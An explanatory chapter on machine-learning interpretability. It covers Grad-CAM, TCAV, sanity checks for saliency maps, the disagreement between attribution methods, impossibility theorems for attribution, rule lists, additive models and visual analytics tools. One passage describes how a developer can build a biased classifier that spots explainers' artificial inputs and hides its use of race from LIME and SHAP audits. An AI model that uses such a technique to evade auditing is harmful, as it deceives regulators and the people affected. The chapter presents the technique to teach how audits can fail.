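Pixel maps are often too speckled to read. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a smoother heatmap from a layer near the end of the network. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in later layers tend to respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and their grids still show roughly where those patterns are.

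To explain the answer "cat", the software follows these steps:

1. It runs the network on the image and takes the score y for "cat", before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. It works backwards from y to the last convolutional layer, and finds how much a small increase in each cell of each channel would change the score.
3. It averages these gradients over each channel's Z cells to get the channel's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
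4. It multiplies every channel by its weight and adds the channels together, cell by cell.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero: heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).

Suppose one channel responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to dog muzzles and has a weight of −0.3. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell where they are 0 and 5 gets −1.5, which becomes zero, so the dog stays dark in the heatmap. If the user asks about "dog" instead, the weights change and the heatmap highlights the dog.

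Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used networks in which the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, so the software enlarges it to cover the photograph. The enlarged heatmap can show that the cat mattered, but not whether its stripes did. To add detail, the researchers multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backprop, an older method that sets negative gradients to zero as it works backward through the network and produces crisp outlines. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

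The Grad-CAM paper tested the faithfulness of heatmaps by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backprop, where 1 would be a perfect match. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still weak.

The method was useful in a test with a biased data set. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network was right on 82% of test images, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%.

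### Testing for a concept

A heatmap over a face does not show whether the network is responding to gender, age or a nurse's cap. The researchers had to guess, and then check the training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people would usually rather ask directly whether a concept mattered. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) lets them do that. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) so that a user can define a concept with examples, even if the network never trained on it.

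To find out whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Around 30 examples were enough in some tests. The software runs the network on both sets and records the values, or activations, in one layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, each photograph becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is at right angles to that boundary and points towards the striped side.

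For each zebra photograph, the software then measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

S = ∇h · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. In a layer with only two units, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80% of the photographs. It doesn't reflect the size of those increases, so it doesn't show that stripes account for 80% of the answer.

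Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a false result in which dots appeared to matter for zebras.

### A question a doctor might ask

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from 0 to 4 by looking for particular signs in a photograph of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that does this grading, and the map for one eye highlighted the edges of lesions. The map shows a doctor where the evidence is in that eye. But a doctor who wanted to know whether the network uses a particular kind of lesion as a sign of mild disease would have to inspect many maps and identify the lesions in each.

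Kim and colleagues used TCAV to test a retinopathy network with example images of each diagnostic sign. For the most severe grade, the signs that doctors rely on had high scores, and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade also scored highly, which fits the network's frequent grading of mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the findings said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight for grade 1. TCAV gave her no way to do so, but it described the problem in terms she could use. This is only one doctor's reaction, and the study did not test whether such findings improve diagnosis.

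Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a problem where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on captioned pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, then removed the captions to see how much the networks had relied on them. TCAV's scores agreed closely with the results. When 50 online workers looked at pixel maps of the same networks, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody tested how well the workers would have understood TCAV's scores.

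TCAV tests only concepts that a user thinks of, and nobody would have thought of the padding at the edge of the aeroplane pictures. Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, search a network for concepts without being given examples. TCAV's direction for a concept also captures whatever the examples have in common, intended or not. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits.

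Researchers still use the control with random examples. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) adapts it for reading a model's neurons with sets of prompts. A reading must pass this test and one other before anyone interprets it. Seven further checks measure how much the result depends on choices such as the number and length of the prompts.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map is any picture of which pixels mattered to a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some methods produce maps that look very much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that traces outlines without a trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird can easily take it as proof that the network recognised the bird, so the researchers designed two tests that don't rely on the map looking sensible.

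The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until nothing the network learned is left. Each stage produces a new map of the same image to compare with the original map. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing general about what the images show, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

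The methods gave very different results when the researchers randomised the weights:

| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Integrated gradients | Still looked like the object, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | The same as integrated gradients |
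| Guided Backprop | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |

Grad-CAM passed but Guided Grad-CAM failed, so the step that sharpened the heatmaps also made them less informative about the network. In Selvaraju and colleagues' own study, people comparing Guided Backprop images from two networks had correctly rated the more accurate network as slightly more reliable. But the networks had different architectures, which alone could have made the images differ.

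Integrated gradients keeps the shape of the object because its formula multiplies by the input. Even random gradients, multiplied by an image of a white digit on black, produce something that looks like a speckled digit. In the second test, the network was trained on shuffled labels, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst who relied on the picture alone could conceivably mistake its map for a genuine explanation.

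### The replies

In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the researchers behind integrated gradients, had already objected that an earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), ignored the signs of the scores and counted black pixels when it compared maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline they score zero whatever the weights are, so any two maps agree on most of the image. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. Integrated gradients therefore depends on the weights, but many displays drop the signs, which hides much of this dependence. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the displays needed more work. The later paper by Adebayo and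 colleagues reports correlations with and without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can make a random network's saliency map look like a trained one's. If a picture contains only one object, both maps may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. They paired photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. This is good evidence that Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

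The test also favours noisy maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise scores almost perfectly on one of the test's main similarity measures, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Plain gradients look like noise, which may partly explain why they passed. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, it still cannot affect the output, and a faithful map should not change there. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop clearly beat both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of what the randomisation test would suggest.

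Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. This narrowed the largest gap between methods from 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the difference. The other randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more disordered, which avoids comparing two maps directly.

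These critics dispute whether the original test can identify a method whose maps are the same for every model, and whether it should rank the other methods. None of them defends such a method. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the original layer-by-layer version for a new type of image model. Yona and Greenfeld suggest instead comparing methods on the task at hand, using artificial images like the espresso and the baboon, where researchers know which part of the picture should matter.

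## Can explanations be relied on, or should the black box be replaced?

An explanation can seem plausible and still misdescribe the model. Randomisation tests showed that some saliency maps hardly depend on the network. LIME and SHAP do depend on the model, because they run it on altered records, but a dishonest developer can hide a model's bias by making it behave differently on those records.

### A biased model that looked fair

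A company could build a biased model that passes a regulator's check with LIME or SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such a model in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. It classified real defendants in the Broward County data by race alone, but switched to a harmless rule, based on an invented feature unrelated to race, for any record that looked artificial. Most of the altered records that LIME and SHAP create look artificial, so the explanations described the harmless rule.

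On the Broward data, LIME ranked the invented feature first in its explanation of every test record, although the disguised model made the same predictions as an openly racist one. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, where the invented feature displaced race for 84% of the records and the disguised model's predictions differed from the openly racist one's on 9% of them. The disguise works only if the model can distinguish real records from altered ones. When the researchers made it worse at this, race returned to the top of the explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence.

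The regulator could have used a simpler test. The model gave every Black defendant one prediction and everyone else the other, so counting its predictions on real records would have exposed the bias. A subtler bias would be harder to catch this way. Explanations that rely on unrealistic records can also mislead honest developers, since any model may behave strangely on such records.

### When the methods disagree

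More often, two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They counted different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs as a conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are different quantities.

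The researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed when explaining a neural network with seven features, trained on the Broward data. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods agreed more about which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.

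On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of explanation methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

In a second study, about 25 researchers and data scientists compared pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when the two conflicted. They favoured Kernel SHAP, choosing it in 67% of the disagreements that included it, but chose the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who said they ran into disagreements in their own work,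 seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two used some measure of faithfulness.

Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition defeats much of the purpose of having them. An analyst who prefers the sensible-looking explanation of a pneumonia model would discard the one that mentions asthma. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that the explanation methods agree more. This reduces the need to choose, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong.

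### What a SHAP score leaves open

A positive SHAP score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference. Many people make both inferences, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved them invalid in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

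A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, x. By completeness, income's score must be

φ = f(x) − average of f

If an applicant scores 0.80 and the average is 0.30, income gets a φ of 0.50. That value would be the same whether earning slightly more would lower the applicant's predicted risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. The lender can also change φ without changing the model near this applicant's income, by altering its output for people who earn far more, which changes the average.

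The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model behaves that way and produces that score. Someone who sees only the score therefore has no guaranteed way to tell whether the risk rises or falls in the model. In the worst case, any rule for deciding between the two is no better than random guessing, because its rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms.

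The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the input, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and all the usual methods recover their behaviour correctly.

The theorem is about the worst case, which includes models that nobody would train, so the researchers also trained 80 ordinary networks on eight data sets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

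A user with a definite question has better options. The plain gradient correctly measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature. For a larger change, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes for a model with ten features and an output that cannot change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. Most models can be run that many times quickly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

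*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose salary and taxable income are almost duplicates in a lender's data. One accurate model may rely on salary, and another, equally accurate, on taxable income. If the lender replaces one model with the other, the ranking must either change or be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked, making the ranking incomplete. Interpretable models are affected too, since retraining can move the weight in a linear formula from one feature to its near-duplicate.

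### Different answers to different questions

Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods answer different questions, so conflicting results need not be errors. For example, when a network's output has levelled off, the plain gradient correctly shows that a tiny change in the input would not affect the output, while integrated gradients correctly attributes the output's earlier rise to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task first, then choosing a method that solves it.

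This reply probably explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. But it doesn't explain why LIME gives different results on repeated runs, or how a model's use of race could be hidden. It also assumes that users know which question each method answers, whereas the people in the survey mostly chose methods by reputation, intuition or habit.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather replace the black box with an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would make the original unnecessary, because it would be the same model in a form people can follow. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one case in ten, users cannot tell which case,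 so they cannot trust the explanation, or therefore the black box. Rudin sees no need to accept this, because an interpretable model is usually about as accurate. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who restates the dilemma and considers it still unsolved.

The first step is sound for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, such as a small decision tree that imitates a large network, but it fails for narrower claims. A counterfactual such as "the model would have approved this loan if the applicant had £8,000 less debt" can be exactly true, and a single query can confirm it, but it can't replace the model because it covers only one person. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish between how accurately a model predicts, how accurately an explanation describes the model,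 and how relevant the explanation is to a particular audience.

Rudin answers that partial explanations leave out too much. A saliency map can highlight the same parts of a photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", in which case it explains neither label. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the model's result, but it doesn't show a judge how to combine the model's score with a fact that isn't in the database, such as how serious the current crime was.

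A faulty explanation is not enough reason to distrust the model itself. It takes away one reason for trust, but it doesn't make the predictions wrong, and a hospital might have other grounds for trusting the model, such as a clinical trial. A faulty explanation can't assure anyone that a model with a good test score has no hidden fault, though it may still help to find one. Rudin writes that even an explained model would have revealed the X-ray network's reliance on irrelevant marks in the image.

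A further objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that COMPAS is probably not linear. It may use age and criminal history in a way that ProPublica's formula could not reproduce, and since both are correlated with race, the formula's race term could have captured part of their effect. ProPublica may therefore have attributed to COMPAS a dependence on race that it didn't have, whereas the explanations in Slack and colleagues' experiment hid a model's actual use of race.

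### Rule lists

Whether an interpretable model is good enough depends on what it looks like and how accurate it is. Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules, which the user applies in order, stopping at the first that fits:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
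3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned it from the Broward data. CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. With 5,000 training records, that means classifying at least 50 more of them correctly.

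Older programs built such lists greedily, by adding whichever rule helped most at each step, and could end up with far more rules than necessary. CORELS finds the best possible list. The number of possible lists is astronomical, but CORELS can rule out most of them without evaluating each one. Once the first two rules of a list have misclassified some people, no later rule can correct those mistakes. If the mistakes plus the penalty for the rules already exceed the total for the best complete list found so far, the program can skip every list that begins with those two rules. With several shortcuts of this kind, CORELS needed less than a minute on the Broward data.

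The list's error rates on those data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin notes that long questionnaires make typing errors more likely. If 1% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error. A prisoner like Rodríguez, who found such a mistake, could work through the three rules again in a minute.

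The list is also crude. It makes the same prediction for a 20-year-old man with no record as for one with three offences, and the prediction for the first man changes when he turns 21 if he still has no record. Being able to read the rules doesn't make them fair, but it does let a defendant object to them.

Scoring systems make finer distinctions. One of Rudin's examples gives a released prisoner one point for having at least two prior arrests, one point for being 18 to 24, and minus one for being 40 or older. Two other items also count toward the total, which converts to a risk of arrest within three years, from 11.9% for a score of −1 to 95.3% for a score of 4. An algorithm chose both the items and the points.

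### Additive models with pairwise terms

An additive model can be much more flexible and still leave nothing hidden. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The function g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. For probabilities, that scale is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant b is the starting point. Each fᵢ is a curve showing how much one feature adds at each of its values, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface showing what two features add together, beyond their separate effects. If all the curves are straight lines and there are no pairs, the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

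Suppose the lender replaces its black box with an additive model, and the applicant with a low income and large debts again scores 0.80:

| Part of the model | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 |
| Income | +0.9 |
| Debt | +1.1 |
| Income and debt together | +0.4 |
| Total | 1.4 |

The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80. SHAP would divide the combined effect of income and debt between the two features, but the table gives it its own line. The table also shows the whole calculation, so the applicant can use it to work out other cases. If the debt were low enough to make the last two amounts zero, the total would be −0.1 and the risk about 0.48. That is still above the lender's limit of 0.45, so paying the debt down to that level would not be enough.

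Training has to find the curves. Statisticians usually build each one from a fixed set of simple pieces, as Doohan, Kook and Burke describe in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025). The computer chooses how much of each piece to use, and a penalty for roughness keeps the curve from following random noise. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used program that grew out of Caruana's work, uses small decision trees instead:

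1. It starts with a flat graph for every feature.
2. It takes one feature and trains a small tree, using that feature alone, to predict the model's current errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's graph.
3. It does the same for the next feature, and keeps going round all the features, often thousands of times.
4. It estimates how much each pair of features would reduce the errors that remain, and trains surfaces for the best pairs in the same way.

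The fourth step keeps the model readable. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, but the 2015 model used only ten pairs.

To read a graph, an analyst finds the feature's value on the horizontal axis and reads off the amount added to the log-odds. A flat stretch means changes within that range don't affect the prediction, except through a pair of features. A sudden jump may reflect a real threshold, a change in treatment or a mistake in the records. The graph describes the model exactly, which makes it much easier to give the account of the procedure "actually applied" that the Court of Justice of the European Union requires.

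An additive model's curves show exactly how it makes predictions, but they can still misrepresent the world. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) plots the number of training records behind each curve and finds that some curves bend sharply where there are no records. An analyst who sees only the curve could mistake the bend for a real effect. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) finds that different algorithms for training additive models lead to different insights, an instance of Breiman's Rashomon effect, which affects readable models too.

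### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for age or blood pressure, where each column has a natural meaning. In Rudin's own example, a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger improvements came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and repairing them, a benefit that a comparison on fixed data misses. But this is one researcher's experience, and larger comparisons better show how often the claim holds.

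*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes, including random forests and neural networks, on 20 data sets, and found the additive models competitive. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 data sets, and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better with more records and features, though their lead shrank over the years. The review isn't a controlled test, because it used each paper's best version of each kind of model, and most of the papers had their own reasons for making the comparison.

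Dimitriadis and colleagues ran a controlled test on 300 data sets. Their additive model with pairs of features ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. These ranks are respectable, but several black boxes did better. The ranks also overstate how well a model that readers can follow would perform, because this model includes every pair of features. With 30 features, a reader would have to inspect 435 surfaces.

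The same researchers tested the models on cases unlike the training data by cutting a region out of each data set, training on the rest and testing on the missing region. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On 18 of 22 data sets, the additive model's R² fell by less than that of LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees (trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors). The average advantage was 0.25, but about three-fifths of that came from two data sets. The researchers had also left out data sets on which both models failed or both did very well. The result is promising for hospitals and banks, whose new cases often differ from their old ones, but it needs repeating.

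Benchmarks of this kind are also less reliable than their size suggests. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier comparisons and kept only 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. On the 51, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when the researchers combined many differently tuned versions of each. Networks pretrained on many other tables did best on small data sets. A combination of all the models was more accurate than any single one, but such a combination is among the hardest kinds of model to interpret.

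The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 data sets. The Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently the best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably ahead at predicting categories, and the characteristics of a data set were little help in telling which method would do best on it. Methods that aimed for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

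These results support a weaker claim than Rudin's. On tables of meaningful features, a good additive model usually comes close to the best black box but doesn't always match it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that the loss will be largest where the outcome depends on many features acting together. How much a small loss matters depends on the use. Losing one percentage point of accuracy over 100,000 loan decisions means 1,000 more mistakes, which a lender would have to weigh against the benefit of finding faults that a readable model makes visible.

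Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require sellers to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Kayser-Bril also suggests the stricter rule, but thinks the obstacle is that nobody will pay for a few conditions they can apply in their head. Complying with the milder rule looks cheap for tabular data, since free software can train the interpretable model. But a company selling a black box has little reason to work hard on a competing model, so someone else would have to check the comparison.

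### Images, language and named concepts

The argument for replacement is much weaker for images and language, because their raw features mean almost nothing on their own. The brightness of one pixel is no evidence for or against a horse. If the horse moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes, but the answer should stay the same. An additive model would need a separate curve for every pixel, and adding terms for pairs would hardly help. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form about 11 billion pairs, and recognising a horse depends on thousands of these numbers at once. Words have more meaning than pixels, but that meaning depends on the words around them, so "good" counts against a film in "not nearly as good as I had hoped".

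Neural networks are so much more accurate here because they build their own features from these combinations. But Bilodeau and colleagues' tests suggest that attributions are least informative on images, so the black boxes that are hardest to replace may also be the hardest to explain.

Some image networks make part of the calculation readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then computes its answer from those alone. To grade a retinal photograph, the first part of the model might score bleeding at 0.9 and small aneurysms at 0.7. The second part, often a short linear formula, would turn those scores into a grade. The doctor who wanted a network to give aneurysms less weight in mild disease could find that weight in the formula. TCAV can only test whether an ordinary network is sensitive to a concept, whereas a bottleneck model has to use the concepts to reach its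 answer.

Training the first part normally requires images labelled for every concept, and paying experts to label them is expensive. If the list of concepts omits something important, the model loses accuracy. Some researchers instead use sparse autoencoders to find concepts in an already trained network and name them afterwards. This saves labelling, but the names are guesses about what activates each one.

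Only the second part of such a model is interpretable in Rudin's sense, since a black box still turns the pixels into concept scores such as "aneurysms, 0.7". The scores can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. If the first part gives slightly higher scores to photographs from one hospital, the hospital affects the grade even though it is not one of the concepts.

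## How does visual analytics let a person examine a model?

An explanation method such as SHAP produces one fixed kind of explanation, and a person still has to decide what to investigate next. Caruana and colleagues found the heart rates of zero by checking the records after a graph looked wrong. Visual analytics tools speed up this kind of investigation by letting an analyst move between the data, the model's outputs and several displays of both.

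### The working loop

Keim and colleagues describe visual analytics as a loop between data, models, displays and the analyst's knowledge. The analyst first cleans and prepares the data. If the analyst then runs an algorithm to produce a model, they use displays to judge it, adjust its settings or choose a different algorithm. If they instead notice something in a display first, they have to confirm it with an automated analysis. Either way, what they learn affects the next round. Keim and colleagues expect switching between displays and automated analysis to expose misleading results early.

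The person contributes knowledge at some stages and perception at others. Cleaning the data takes knowledge of the subject, since an algorithm may process a heart rate of zero like any other value. Reading a display relies more on perception. Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, point out that people see many related items, such as a clump of dots, as a single pattern and can then reason about it as a unit. Explaining the pattern again takes knowledge. A doctor can suggest that intensive care is behind the asthma effect even if the records contain no information about that care. The computer then does most of the testing, because people also see patterns in random dots.

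Perception is also selective. Keim and colleagues note that people actively look for whatever is relevant to their current task. An analyst checking whether a network has found the aeroplane in a picture may not notice that the network is also using the padding at the edge.

### A session with ActiVis

ActiVis is a tool for examining neural networks that researchers from Georgia Tech and Facebook designed with more than 15 of Facebook's engineers and data scientists. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ActiVis*, describe its four main displays:

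- a diagram of the network's operations, where the user picks a layer to inspect
- a table of how strongly each neuron in that layer responds, with a column for each neuron and a row for each example or group of examples
- a projection, which places the examples on a flat plot so that those with similar responses are close together
- a panel that separates the examples the network got right from those it got wrong

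These views are linked, so a selection in one also appears in the others. For instance, pointing at a group's row in the table highlights its members in the projection.

Kahng and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary analyst, Susan, and a real set of 5,500 questions. Her network sorts the questions into six types, such as those asking for a number, a place or a description. In the table, the neurons' average responses to the six types look clearly different, which is a good sign. But the types overlap in the projection, so Susan suspects that the network is misclassifying some questions. The panel shows that it got many of the number questions wrong. She adds four number questions to the table, two that the network classified correctly and two that it didn't, and finds that the neurons respond to them very differently.

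The colours in the panel show that the network misclassified many of these questions as requests for a description. Susan reads them and notices that they often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" Requests for a description typically begin that way too, so she suspects that the opening words cause the errors. To check, she groups all the questions that begin with "What is" and adds the group to the table. The network's responses to the group form no clear pattern. Susan concludes that the network may not have learned to tell the different meanings apart, and trains new versions that process longer runs of words.

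Her hypothesis is plausible, but the last check is weak. The group contains questions of several types, so its average could look blurred even if the network sorted every one correctly. She could test the hypothesis better by comparing the error rate on "What is" questions with the rate on the rest, or by changing the example to "How wide is a golf ball?" and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

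Searching through many groups also turns up false leads. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong at random. A group of 20 questions has about a 4% chance of containing five or more errors, so an analyst who looks at 50 such groups should expect to find about two with that many. Testing a suspected weakness on fresh records guards against this.

Facebook added ActiVis to its internal machine-learning platform, and three of the company's engineers and data scientists each tried it for an hour on their own text models. One was building a model to detect when a writer needs transport, and liked being able to compare familiar test sentences with other examples. Another noticed that some neurons never responded and that very different texts sometimes produced similar responses, and decided to change the training settings. These are useful leads, but Kahng and colleagues left the tool's effect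 on model training to a later, longer study.

### Editing a record and comparing two models

Google's What-If Tool works with any type of model and lets a user change a record and run the model again. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate it on American census records with a neural network and a linear classifier, which both predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

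To compare the models, the tool plots each person as a dot, with the network's score on one axis and the linear classifier's on the other. The two scores are similar for dots near the diagonal, so the analyst can go straight to the dots far from it. One such dot represents a person with capital gains of $3,411. The linear classifier predicted a high income for this person, but the network's score for a high income was only 0.336. When the analyst raised the capital gains to $20,000, the network's score rose to 0.991.

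This suggests that the network treats larger gains as a sign of higher income. But the tool also found the most similar person for whom the network did predict a high income, and that person had no capital gains. A plot of the network's score over the whole range of gains explained the conflict. The network treated small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income, while zero was not much evidence either way. About 90% of the people had zero, and an economist might want to know whether that meant they had no gains or had not answered the question.

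The tool looks for counterfactuals among real records, whereas Wachter and colleagues' method constructs new ones. A real record is at least possible, but it usually differs in several ways. The similar person in this example was also slightly younger and worked longer hours, so the comparison alone could not show which difference mattered.

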